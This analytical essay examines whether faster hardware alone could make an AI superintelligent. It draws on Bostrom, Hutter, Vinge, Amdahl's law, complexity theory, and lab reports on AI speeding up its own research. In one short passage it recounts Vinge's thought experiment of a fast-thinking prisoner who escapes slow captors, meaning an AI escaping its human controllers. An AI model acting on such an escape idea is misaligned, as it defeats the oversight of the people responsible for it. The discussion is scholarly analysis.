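This argument adds a conclusion about superintelligence to the multiplier version of the speed claim. The word "soon" depends on premise 2. If fast enough hardware already exists when somebody builds the first human-level AI, making it superhuman would take more chips and electricity but no further discovery.

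### Something worth speeding up

Only premise 1 supplies any ability. Suppose the argument instead starts with a translation program that handles contracts well but misses jokes. At 10,000 times the speed, the program gets 10,000 jokes wrong in the time it used to spend on one, and nothing in premises 2 and 3 makes it understand them. Critics often make this point with the example of a sped-up dog. To reach the conclusion, one would have to add that enough speed creates the missing ability, which is the causal version of the claim. People can switch from one version to the other without noticing, because both begin with the impressive speed of computers.

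A whole brain emulation would satisfy premise 1 almost automatically. If a simulation of a physicist's brain is accurate enough, it can do physics. This assumes that a computer can reproduce whatever the brain does. Hutter makes the stronger assumption that an idealized computer could calculate everything that happens in nature, though he thinks his conclusions seldom depend on it. Nobody is close to emulating a human brain, so for now this is only a hypothetical example of a machine that would satisfy premise 1.

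Premise 1 is harder to judge for language models, because a year's work is more than many short tasks. A person who spends a year on a problem remembers in December what went wrong in March. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories on the ten-ability test, and the longest tasks that recent models can finish take a skilled person about a week. If such a model ran a thousand times faster, it would do a thousand weeks' worth of these tasks every week. It might still fail at a project that takes one person twenty years, unless notes in a file can substitute well enough for memory.

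### How much faster is the hardware?

Bostrom's 2014 book compares the speeds of brain and computer components. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres per second or less, while light, which can carry signals between processors, travels at 300 million metres per second, 2.5 million times as fast.

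But a brain has a great many components working at once. Hutter cites estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> floating-point operations per second. A single processor core doing 2 billion per second would need between six days and two months to emulate one second of brain activity. Although each of its steps is ten million times faster than a neuron's, the emulation would run at least half a million times slower than the brain.

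Matching a brain's speed therefore takes parallel hardware. A current AI chip can do very roughly 10<sup>15</sup> simple arithmetic operations per second. By that count, one to ten chips could match a brain's speed, and 10,000 to 100,000 chips could run an emulation 10,000 times faster. Companies already own that many. But the count is optimistic because the chips would have to exchange data constantly. Genewein and colleagues warn that as AI models grow, moving data between memory and processors, or between machines, can take more time than anything else.

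Distance also limits speed. The fastest nerve signals cross a brain in about a thousandth of a second. In an emulation running 10,000 times faster, the same signal would have to arrive within a ten-millionth of a second, during which light travels 30 metres. In one running a million times faster, light would have time to travel only 30 centimetres. Unless programmers found a way to reduce long-distance traffic, the whole machine would have to be about the size of a shoebox. This makes a million-fold speedup much more doubtful than a 10,000-fold one.

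Existing AI models fall far short of either figure. A model that writes 100 tokens per second, a fairly ordinary rate for a commercial service, produces around 4,500 words a minute, about thirty times the pace of speech. Each token takes a hundredth of a second, long enough for a neuron to fire twice and for a 2-gigahertz processor to go through 20 million cycles. The hardware loses most of its speed advantage because each token requires a huge number of multiplications.

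Words per minute is also a poor measure of thinking. People do a lot of thinking without words, and a model may write thousands of tokens on a puzzle that a person solves at a glance. Time to finish a task is a better measure. METR found that AI agents are typically several times faster than experts on the tasks the agents complete, partly because the agents take fewer actions.

The gains are much larger on some jobs. Genewein and colleagues mention Bun, a 500,000-line program that AI translated from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A programmer translating 200 lines a day would need about ten years. But many copies of a model can work on different files at the same time, so we can't tell from the elapsed time how fast any one copy was thinking.

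### A year in 53 minutes

The emulation in Bostrom's example runs at 10,000 times human speed. A year contains about 526,000 minutes, so the emulation completes a year of thought in about 53 minutes, slightly faster than premise 3 requires. At a million times human speed, a thousand years of thought takes under nine hours, or roughly one working day.

| Speed relative to a person | A year of thought takes | A one-minute wait feels like | A one-day experiment feels like |
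|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 37 days | 10 minutes | 10 days |
| 10,000 times | 53 minutes | 7 days | 27 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 32 seconds | 1.9 years | 2,700 years |

A faster mind experiences longer waits for anything that happens at normal speed. If a human colleague takes a minute to answer a question, the 10,000-fold emulation experiences a wait of about a week. Bostrom expects such a mind to prefer working with digital objects because of these delays. A mathematician could probably still work well, but a biologist who had to leave a sample in an incubator overnight would be idle for years of subjective time.

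The arithmetic measures the amount of thinking but not its value. A person who has thought about one problem for 999 years may gain very little from the thousandth.

### Does a faster thinker count as more intelligent?

Suppose two equally capable engineers each design a bridge, and one of them thinks 10,000 times faster than the other. If each does a year's worth of thinking, their designs should be equally good, though the fast engineer will finish within an hour. But if both have to stop after an hour of real time, the fast engineer will have done a year's worth of thinking and will almost certainly have the better design.

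So premise 3 is true for a fixed amount of elapsed time but false for a fixed amount of thinking. Definitions and tests of intelligence differ in which of these they fix.

| Definition or test | Does speed count? |
|---|---|
| Legg-Hutter measure | No. The environment waits for each action. |
| Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency | No. It depends on the amount of experience, not on hours. |
| METR's time horizon | No. The hours are those a human needs for the task. |
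| Good's and Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence | Only on tasks where doing well includes being quick |
| The ten-ability test | Yes, for 10 points out of 100 |
| Timed IQ tests | Yes, on the timed parts |
| The ASI threshold of Genewein and colleagues | Yes. An ASI needs perhaps a tenth of the time or less, as well as better results. |

IQ scores depend partly on speed. In the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used test, two of the ten core subtests mainly measure speed. In one, people copy as many symbols as they can in two minutes. If an average adult's mind and hands worked ten times faster, their IQ score would rise even if their vocabulary stayed the same. Whether people who are naturally quick also reason better is a separate, empirical question.

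Speed can make only a small difference to the total score on the ten-ability test. GPT-5 got 3 points out of 10 for speed, so full marks would have raised its total from 57 to 64.

DeepMind's threshold makes speed necessary but not sufficient for ASI. Still, Genewein and colleagues come close to accepting the whole argument from speed. They imagine millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's AIs, and find it hard to deny that this would be the step from AGI to ASI, even though no single AI would be above human level. But the example combines speed with many copies, so it doesn't show that speed alone would be enough.

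Hutter considers premise 3 from the agent's side. If an agent and its surroundings speed up equally, the agent behaves as before. If only the agent speeds up, it has longer to think about each observation, so it should make better decisions. But it also receives less new information per hour of its own thinking. A sped-up doctor waiting for a blood test could spend a subjective year on the patient's existing notes and still not know the result. Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with a limited amount of information, though he is much less sure of this than of the opposite limit, on how much information a slow agent can use.

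Some tasks limit how well anyone can perform, too. Hutter's example is a world that consists only of games of tic-tac-toe. A player who never makes a mistake cannot become more intelligent in that world, and a faster player only reaches the same draw sooner. Chess also has a perfect strategy in principle, but nobody can compute it, so extra speed can keep improving a chess program. Hutter concludes that it is hard to draw a clear line between speed and intelligence. That seems right for programs like this, whose choice of move depends on how long they run. It is less obvious for two programs that always give the same answers and differ only in how long they take.

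### Explosions of speed and of intelligence

"Soon" gets a more dramatic meaning if fast machines design faster ones. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, put forward a model of this in 1985. Hutter presents it in a short version that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave in 1996. Computing speed doubles about every two years because people do two years' work on it. Once human-level AIs take over the work, a doubling takes two years of *their* time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AIs now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on:

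2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

At the end of each doubling, the AIs are 4 / (4 − *t*) times as fast as they were at human level, where *t* is the number of years since they reached it. The formula gives 2 after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a half. After 20 doublings the AIs are a million times as fast, and only two minutes of the four years remain. At *t* = 4 the formula goes to infinity, which mathematicians call a singularity.

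The laws of physics probably rule out infinite speed, as Hutter says, but he adds that today's computers are very far from the physical limits. It is more useful to ask whether the acceleration would start at all. The model assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, but past doublings have become harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping chips improving at the traditional rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Spread over roughly 20 doublings, that is about 16% more work for each doubling than for the one before. With this correction, the model's total time rises from four years to just under five. The rising difficulty of research would stop the acceleration only if each doubling took at least twice as much work as the last.

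A more serious problem is that making a faster chip also involves building factories and testing prototypes. If every doubling includes ten weeks of such work that faster thinking cannot shorten, speed can double at most about five times a year. Speed could still increase about 32-fold every year, but there would be no singularity.

The philosopher David Chalmers discusses Solomonoff's model in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) and distinguishes a *speed explosion* from an intelligence explosion. He points out that either could happen without the other, although they would work well together. More intelligent machines could find better ways to build fast hardware, and fast hardware would let them finish their research sooner. After 20 doublings, Solomonoff's AIs are a million times faster, but nothing in the model makes them better at reasoning than they were at the start.

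Hutter takes the distinction further with his simulated world. If all additional computing power goes into running a simulated town and its inhabitants faster by the same factor, their clocks speed up along with their thoughts, so they notice no gain. The town's best chess player, for example, still has the same time for each move and still beats the same opponents.

People outside would see the town accelerate until they could no longer follow it. Hutter suggests that, for a while, they could record events there and study them in slow motion. This would be a way to tell a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. If only speed had increased, a slow enough recording would show people having ordinary arguments, but if the inhabitants had become much more intelligent, their reasoning might be just as hard to follow at any playback speed.

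The town's speed still has value. At 10,000 times normal speed, it could produce 27 years of research for every day that passes outside. The gain exists only relative to normal time, but that is the time that matters to someone outside who needs a cure or has a rival to beat.

### Waiting for experiments

A faster mind could do twenty-seven years of research a day only if the research consisted of thinking. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, disputed that research works this way in a 2008 essay called *Thinkism*, his name for the belief that greater intelligence alone can solve research problems. His main examples are medical. He argues that no mind could work out how cells age just by reading everything biologists have published and thinking about it, because the answer isn't there. Somebody has to do more experiments, and faster thinking doesn't make cells grow faster.

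Genewein and colleagues agree that digital researchers running at superhuman speed would have to wait for experiments, including some purely digital ones. They also discuss a deeper worry, that a fast model would mostly rearrange the concepts people had already given it. Suppose developers trained a modern language model on as much text as usual, but included only science from before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. The thought experiment is suggestive, but its outcome is a guess until somebody tries it, and Newton himself had only earlier knowledge to start from.

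Kelly's objection has several possible replies:

- Some subjects need no experiments. Mathematics is the obvious one, and many of AI's most spectacular results are in mathematics. One that Genewein and colleagues list is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that when an outside force acts on the fluid, a solution can become infinite in a finite time. Success in mathematics limits Kelly's objection, but it is also the pattern he would expect.
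- Existing data may hold more than people have got out of them. AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from shapes that laboratories had already measured, and it can save a laboratory months of work on a new one. It could not have done so without decades of earlier experiments.
- A fast thinker could plan better. With a subjective year to think between one experiment and the next, even an ordinary scientist might choose more informative experiments and need fewer of them.
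- Faster computers can run simulations faster, and a laboratory can do many physical experiments in parallel. Neither helps much if the simulation is inaccurate or each experiment depends on the last.

How much the remaining waits matter is a question of arithmetic. The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave the argument behind the answer in 1967, for computers with many processors. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

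1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

A ten-year project to develop a battery might consist of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for test cells to wear out. A machine that thinks a million times faster would reduce the nine years to less than five minutes. The project would still take just over a year, so it would be almost ten times faster, and no further increase in thinking speed could make it more than ten times faster.

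| Share of the project that speeds up | That share runs 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If faster thinking can shorten 90% of research time, a hundredfold increase in thinking speed already gives most of the possible benefit. The share of research that speeds up therefore matters far more than whether hardware could reach 10,000 or a million times brain speed. The AI Impacts surveys described an intelligence explosion as technological progress becoming more than ten times faster. If a tenth of research time is unavoidable waiting, faster thinking alone would not quite reach that threshold.

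Amdahl's law assumes that the project stays the same, but a fast thinker could change the project. The battery team might find a way to predict wear from the first month of testing, which would raise the maximum speedup from tenfold to well over fiftyfold. Kelly is right that progress does not speed up as much as thinking does, but the gap depends on how much of the waiting good ideas can remove. Even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of research into each year.

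### Google DeepMind's accounts of its own pace

AI research is a good place to look for these effects, because AI already does a large part of the programming. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on a model the company released in October, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also reports that AI is automating some parts of the research while people remain involved.

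The Russian news article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives figures from the report. AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes that staff hand over entirely to an AI agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, so about 88% still need human work. People are also still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run has gone wrong.

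Amdahl's law may explain why so much automated coding might have so little effect. If, for illustration, writing code took up 40% of the research effort and AI did three quarters of it instantly, research would become at most 1.4 times as fast, and less than that once people had checked the code. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* describes a real example from 2025, when the company's AlphaEvolve agent made a key component of Gemini 23% faster. By the company's account at the time, this cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the component had accounted for only about a twentieth of that time.

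The lab also tracks its models' abilities with an index based on 92 tests. The index has risen by 0.118 points a month since April 1, 2026, compared with 0.091 before. This increase of about 30% is not statistically significant, so it could be chance. The Argon model did better than the trend predicted, which the company credited to more investment and computing power. The finding of no significant acceleration also relied on a survey of only 12 senior staff, so a modest speed-up could easily have been missed.

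Others at Google gave a different impression. In the week of Argon's release, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was getting onto the track of recursive self-improvement, with Gemini models helping to create their successors. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had replaced Demis Hassabis as head of DeepMind in August, attributed the lab's faster pace and better models to advances in this kind of self-improvement in an interview with the *Financial Times* at the end of November, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*.

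The accounts may be less contradictory than they look. The published figures on code changes stop in September, and Google had released more models by the time Kavukcuoglu spoke. His remarks and the safety report may also be about different things. AI can contribute a lot to each new model without speeding up the lab much overall if the research is getting harder at the same time. According to Xataka, he didn't explain how the method works, and he gave much of the credit to investments from six or seven months earlier. Investors were worried about Google's AI spending when he spoke, which is a reason to give more weight to the October figures until the company publishes newer ones.

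According to Acento's *Salto en capacidades de IA se debe al autodesarrollo*, he also said that Google would never completely give up human oversight, for fear of losing control of a superintelligence. Human review still takes time, so as the models get faster, waiting for a person's approval takes up a larger share of each project.

Figures for Anthropic show a similar loss from one stage of the work to the next. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, the company's engineers now add about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated that AI had increased their output about fourfold, and Anthropic warns that these figures probably overstate the real gain. METR estimates that the company's overall AI progress has become about twice as fast. The three numbers come from different methods and dates,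 and METR's includes gains that have nothing to do with AI.

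## Can speed make up for missing ability?

A faster machine gets more use out of the abilities it already has. The causal version of the speed claim is stronger, because it is true only if speed can create abilities the machine lacked. The usual objection is a thought experiment about a dog.

### The sped-up dog

In *Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed. He asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight, and he plainly expected that it would not.

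Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that merely thinks fast *weakly superhuman*, and kept the term *strong superhumanity* for a mind that differs in more than clock speed. Bostrom draws much the same line between speed and quality superintelligence. Vinge thought even the weak kind would be hard to control. He imagined a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly than he does. With only ordinary human abilities, the prisoner would almost certainly find a way out within a few years of his own time, and three of those years would last about a minute and a half for the captors.

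In *Re: Genius dogs*, a message to an online mailing list, Anders Sandberg (1997) distinguished *qualitative intelligence*, the ability to find good solutions to problems, from *quantitative intelligence*, the ability to solve many problems in a given period. He held that speeding up a mind increases only the quantitative kind, so a dog whose brain runs as a computer simulation will still be a dog after thousands of years.

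This division is too simple when there is a deadline, since a chess program with limited time finds better moves on a faster processor. But speed cannot give a mind a better answer than it would have reached with unlimited time, and Sandberg seems to have meant that limit.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh developed the example into the "fast thinking dog" argument in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He argued that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess, in reply to those who expected silicon's speed advantage over brains to help machine intelligence rapidly surpass ours. He quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker's 2008 remark that processing power is not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Walsh accepted that faster computers had helped AI systems learn from more data, and he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. He doubted only that a higher clock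 speed could replace the years of experience and training that human intelligence depends on.

The argument works well against the claim that being more intelligent just means processing information faster. By that definition, a dog's brain sped up a million times would be more intelligent than Einstein. Someone could still use the word "intelligent" that way, but it would then have little to do with solving problems.

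The dog is a counterexample to the causal version, the general rule that more speed brings new kinds of ability. If a dog could never learn chess, however long it lived, then no amount of extra speed would help, because speed only fits more of the same steps into each hour. The argument does not refute the weaker claim that speed lets a system finish in time what it would otherwise finish too late. It also does not refute the multiplier version, because that version is about systems that are already generally capable.

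### Nobody has run the experiment

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replies that the dog argument rests on intuition. Nobody has taught a dog chess, but nobody has had thousands of years to try or can yet simulate a dog accurately enough to find out whether it could learn. He adds that trainers have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic, and that a dog's brain is a neural network much like a human one. A dog's brain might lack the structures that language requires, but Yampolskiy cites reports of people who are missing most of their brain and have nearly normal abilities, which suggest to him that brain structures are quite general.

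He is right that the claim is untested, but his examples of training involve teaching, not speed. A trained animal gets lessons carefully designed by someone who already knows the answer, while Vinge's dog only gets more time to live as a dog. A dog that thought a million times faster would also need a teacher who could keep up with it. The brain damage cases are even weaker evidence. They show that a human brain can sometimes develop human abilities despite a serious loss of tissue, not that a dog's brain could develop abilities no dog has ever had.

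Yampolskiy also gives the example of the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that is too slow to recognize live speech but could do it if sped up. The extra speed only lets the chip keep up with live speech. Somebody must already have written the speech-recognition program, and the slow chip could run the same program on a recording and deliver the transcript days later.

His remaining reply is that most IQ tests are timed, so a faster mind would score higher. But the dog cannot read the questions, so extra time would not improve its score.

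### Better ways of representing a problem

Kaj Sotala draws on research on human experts in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* He asks how far AI could improve on people in two main parts of expertise, pattern recognition and simulation (working out in the mind what would happen). *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) cites his work as an answer to the dog argument and suggests that powerful mental representations could let an AI quickly overtake people in the quality of its thinking.

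A representation is the form in which a mind holds a problem. Most adults can multiply 47 by 36 on paper, but few could do it using only Roman numerals. The numbers are the same, but ordinary digits allow a simple method. A machine might have representations of molecules or legal systems that improve on ours as much as ordinary digits improve on Roman numerals.

This is a good reason to think that machines could surpass people in more than speed. It is not a reason to think that speed alone would be enough, because the dog lacks a suitable representation of chess. Speed could still help indirectly, since a learner that practises faster may build up an expert's store of patterns sooner, as long as it can form such patterns and its practice can speed up along with its thinking.

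Everitt and colleagues add that the possibility of brain emulation undermines the dog argument. But a sped-up emulation of a person gets its abilities from the brain it copies, so it supports the multiplier version but not the causal one.

### Einstein at a thousand times normal speed

In a debate with Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that almost anyone would call an AI superintelligent if it had the thoughts Albert Einstein would have had, only a thousand times faster (Aaronson, 2022, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*). Given the physics of 1904, he argued, the AI would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity, which took Einstein another decade, a few days later.

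Pinker objected that Einstein's brilliance was not an all-purpose power. In the early 1950s Einstein thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, and Pinker doubted that making such pronouncements in seconds would qualify a system as superintelligent. He also described science as a search through a space of possible theories that grows exponentially with their complexity. A thousandfold speedup would be a "rounding error" in the time needed to find a correct theory. Scientists succeed by looking in the tiny part of the space where true theories are likely to be, and Pinker thought this depends on the quality of their intelligence.

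Aaronson answered that the simulated Einstein already had Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through that space before being sped up. He is right, so his example is a case of the multiplier version. Pinker's point about search applies better to someone without that talent. In a comment on the debate, the computer scientist Ernest Davis described such a person, a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejects relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution. Such a scientist would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers at a thousand times normal speed.

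Davis also doubted that even a faster Einstein would have discovered much more. Aaronson agreed that a thousand years might have added little, but he thought this would be surprising and shouldn't be assumed. Einstein spent much of his later career on a unified theory of physics that never worked, which gives Davis some support.

### Twenty poodles and a universal computer

A much more general argument for speed comes from the theory of computation. A *Turing machine* is a simplified model of a computer. It reads and writes one symbol at a time on an unlimited tape, and a fixed table of rules determines each step. A *universal* Turing machine can run any program that somebody writes on its tape. In the message that started the discussion Sandberg joined, Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, argued roughly as follows:

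1. With enough scrap paper, time and patience, any person of normal intelligence can do everything that a universal Turing machine does.
2. A Turing machine can compute whatever a brain computes, and whatever a superintelligence of finite size computes.
3. So a person who follows the right program step by step will eventually produce a superintelligence's answers.
4. If the person runs fast enough, the answers will also arrive quickly.

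If this is right, a difference in quality between two minds might reduce to a difference in speed. Bostrom thought that even dogs, working together, could run a simulation of a human genius. He proposed teaching twenty poodles to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw, then simulating their brains on an enormous computer. The virtual poodles would run up and down a virtual tape and carry out the simple instructions written on it. Since a bored dog makes mistakes, the majority would decide each step, and any dog that disagreed would get a virtual electric shock.

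Dogs are very inefficient computer hardware, but theory suggests a limit to how much inefficient hardware slows a computation. Princeton University's *6.6 Intractability* describes the *extended Church-Turing thesis*, a widely used but unproven assumption. Under this thesis, if any physical device can solve a problem in time *T*, a Turing machine can solve it in time *T*<sup>k</sup>, where *k* is fixed for that problem. If *k* = 2, a job of a million steps would take a trillion. Enough speed can therefore make up for inefficient hardware, though quantum computers may be an exception to the thesis.

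Simulating a brain by hand would take a very long time, however. According to Knuth's *Mathematics and Computer Science* (1976), a person with pencil and paper needs about five seconds to add two ten-digit numbers. On the lower of the estimates that Hutter cites, a brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations per second. At five seconds per operation, a person would need about 160 million years to work through one second of brain activity, or about 160 years if sped up a million times.

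Bostrom's argument also depends on unlimited scrap paper. Without paper, most people cannot reliably multiply two eight-digit numbers, however long they have, because they lose track of the intermediate results. Speed can replace some kinds of memory. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, mentions the trade-off between speed and storage, in which a computer can either keep a table of answers or work out each one when needed. But nobody can work out a forgotten telephone number by thinking faster. Wilks suggests that a superintelligence might depend more on a very large memory that it can search well than on speed.

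A larger gap is that somebody has to supply the program. Hal Finney (1997), in another reply titled *Re: Genius dogs*, objected that Bostrom had in effect assumed that superintelligence already existed, since an ordinary computer could run the same program much more efficiently than a pack of dogs. Finney thought the interesting question was how hard the program would be to create. He doubted that an average person could come up with general relativity, however long they thought about it. He suggested testing this kind of claim by giving an average person unlimited time on hard problems from Mensa, the high-IQ society, though he thought cheating might be difficult to prevent.

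Bostrom's follow-up (1997), also titled *Re: Genius dogs*, proposed that the program might be easy to find. A rule for general intelligence might be simple enough to write on the back of an envelope, and a clever person might discover it in a few months or even an afternoon. He guessed that nobody had found it because it would be too inefficient to be useful in practice.

Another dispute was about which part of the system would be intelligent. The issue goes back to Searle's *Chinese room*, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a book of rules. In a further reply to Bostrom, Yudkowsky (1997) argued that the program is superintelligent and the person or dog who carries out its steps is not. Bostrom agreed that the whole system of dogs would be superintelligent, but not the individual dogs. Sandberg compared the dogs to neurons,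 which are not intelligent either.

Who or what is intelligent may not matter to someone who only wants the answers, but it does matter for the causal version. A child who follows the steps of long division gets correct answers without knowing why the method works, and going faster does not make the child better at inventing methods. Finney asked whether a person sped up a million times would be superintelligent when using "his own native reasoning powers". Bostrom said yes, given enough motivation and no trouble with the senses, but he also assumed that somebody had taught the person the right algorithm. His answer therefore leaves most of Finney's question open, because Finney was asking what the person could work out without being taught.

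Yampolskiy reports that some experts consider human-level intelligence a special threshold because people, given unlimited resources, can compute anything a Turing machine can. This universality could help explain why a sped-up human would achieve so much more than a sped-up dog. But it is too easy to achieve to be the whole explanation if twenty trained poodles can also form a universal computer. People can also invent and choose programs, which the poodles cannot do.

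### Where search replaces insight

Speed can replace insight in some problems. A thief who doesn't know the code of a four-digit lock can try all 10,000 combinations. This works only if the thief can list the possibilities and recognize the right one, and if there are few enough to try.

Knuth gives the example of factoring the 39-digit number 2<sup>128</sup> + 1, which is the product of two smaller whole numbers. The obvious way to find them is to try dividing by one number after another, which would take about 2,000 years at a million attempts per second. In 1970 two mathematicians found the factors in about an hour and a half of computer time, using methods that had developed over some 160 years. A computer making a million times as many attempts per second could have found the same factors by the obvious method in about 17 hours, so for this problem a large enough increase in speed can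 make up for not knowing the better methods.

Another of his examples is about *Latin squares* of order 10, which are ten-by-ten grids in which every row and column contains each digit from 0 to 9 exactly once. In 1952 mathematicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to know whether a particular square had a "mate", a second Latin square that they could lay over the first without repeating any pair of digits. Their computer began trying every possible way to fill in the mate, cell by cell. They switched it off after many hours because a complete search would have taken several hundred more years.

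The mathematician Parker later found a better method. He listed all the ways to place the ten 0s in the mate, which numbered only about 100 for each cell in the first column. He did the same for the 1s, the 2s and so on, then looked for placements that fitted together. In 1959 his program ran for less than a minute on a slow computer and found that the square had exactly one mate. Knuth estimated that this idea made the search about 100 billion times faster. If computer speed doubles every two years, hardware would take about 73 years to provide the same gain.

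Mathematicians eventually proved by hand that such pairs of squares exist for every order above 6, by generalizing patterns from smaller squares. Searching one order at a time could never have proved this, because there are infinitely many orders.

### AIXItl

Hutter worked out how far exhaustive search could go if computation were almost free. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) describes his AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, the ideal agent at the top of the Legg-Hutter scale. AIXItl works like this:

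1. Choose a maximum program length of *l* bits and a maximum computing time *t* for each turn.
2. Go through every possible mathematical proof up to a chosen length. Keep each program of at most *l* bits that one of these proofs shows will never overestimate its future reward.
3. On each turn, let every remaining program run for time *t*, propose an action and claim a reward for it.
4. Take the action with the highest claimed reward, observe the result and start the next turn.

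Hutter proved that, by a measure based on these claims, AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any program within the limits that can justify its own claims in this way. If a program equivalent to a human genius meets those conditions, AIXItl will match it without anyone having to understand how the genius thinks. AIXItl is also very short, because it consists of little more than a fixed set of instructions and the values of its limits. This supports Bostrom's guess that a general recipe for intelligence could be simple and useless in practice.

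The time for each turn grows in proportion to 2<sup>l</sup> × *t*. Hutter compares the idea to monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually types Shakespeare. He grants that human thinking is better than this blind search, but "only" in computation time, not in the quality of the results.

A program of 1,000 bits is 125 bytes long, about as much text as one short sentence. There are about 10<sup>301</sup> such programs. Knuth calculated that fewer than 10<sup>125</sup> cubes smaller than a proton would fill the known universe. If each cube were a computer that could run a billion billion programs per second, together they would still need about 10<sup>150</sup> years for a single turn. The universe is about 10<sup>10</sup> years old. Checking the proofs would take even longer than running the programs.

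In principle, enough speed could make up for any missing ability that a program could provide. But each extra bit of program length doubles the work. If AIXItl ran a million times faster, it could search programs only about 20 bits longer in the same time, which is two or three more characters of text.

### What a millionfold speed-up buys

How much a faster computer helps depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. *Computers and Intractability* (Garey and Johnson, 1979) defines the *time complexity* of a method as the longest time it needs for any problem of a given size. The table below compares a computer that performs a million steps per second with one that is a million times faster, giving each one hour.

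| Steps for *n* items | Example | Largest *n* in an hour | Largest *n* when a million times faster | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | Looking for a name in an unsorted list | 3.6 billion | 3,600 trillion | 1,000,000 times |
| *n*<sup>2</sup> | Comparing every item with every other | 60,000 | 60 million | 1,000 times |
| *n*<sup>3</sup> | Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers by the standard method | 1,530 | 153,000 | 100 times |
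| 2<sup>n</sup> | Trying every possible selection from *n* items | 31 | 51 | 20 more items |
| 3<sup>n</sup> | Trying every way to sort *n* items into three boxes | 20 | 32 | 12 more items |

In the cubic row, the gain is a factor of 100 because 100<sup>3</sup> is a million. In the 2<sup>n</sup> row, each additional item doubles the work, and twenty doublings multiply it by about a million. The slower computer takes one second to try every selection from 20 items, 12.7 days for 40 items, and 366 centuries for 60, according to *Orders of Magnitude*, a web page that reproduces tables from Garey and Johnson's book.

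These figures help explain Pinker's remark about rounding errors. One reader of the debate correctly objected that a thousandfold speed-up makes any particular search finish a thousand times sooner. But if the work doubles with each extra item, that speed-up lets a search cover only ten more items in the same time, which is nearer to what Pinker meant.

It is much less clear which row of the table describes scientific thinking. A search through a large number of possibilities can still be fast, since a good method may never look at most of them. Parker's program searched the same set of possible squares as the one in Los Angeles but ruled out nearly all of them at once. Pinker inferred that speed would help little because the number of possible theories grows exponentially, but that growth alone does not show that the search must be slow. The gain from speed depends on the method a thinker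 already has, and nobody knows the time complexity of the methods physicists use.

### Worst cases and everyday cases

Walsh used computational complexity in a separate argument against runaway machine intelligence. Even if computers keep improving exponentially, the work some problems require grows faster still, and other problems are impossible for any computer. He concluded that complexity would probably limit how well AI can do on many problems.

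He conceded an important weakness in this argument. Much of complexity theory is about the worst case, the hardest problem of a given size, while AI often relies on *heuristics*, rules of thumb that usually work. For problems with no known efficient exact method, Garey and Johnson similarly suggest looking for a fast method that handles the special cases that matter, using one that is usually fast but sometimes very slow, or settling for a solution that meets most of the requirements. A delivery company, for example, may accept a route through 200 towns that is 3% longer than the shortest possible one.

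Walsh argued that heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence could not solve some classes of problem well, or even approximately. That may be true, but people can't solve those problems either. As Yampolskiy replied, a machine does not have to solve impossible problems to count as superintelligent, and there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. He was less convincing when he suggested that quantum computers, or kinds of computer not yet invented, could avoid most of the limits. Quantum computers are known to be much faster on certain problems, such as factoring large numbers, but nobody has shown that they can solve hard search problems quickly in general.

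Complexity is therefore a weak reason to think that machines cannot far surpass people, but a better reason to doubt that they could do so through speed alone. Yampolskiy had written in earlier work that any improvement on problems computers can solve only approximately would come from more hardware, not higher intelligence. The history of the Latin squares suggests otherwise, at least for hard searches, because Parker's idea did more than decades of faster hardware could have. A company planning its deliveries will often gain more from a better heuristic than from a faster computer, and a person or machine has to devise that heuristic.

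## Mental speed and intelligence in people

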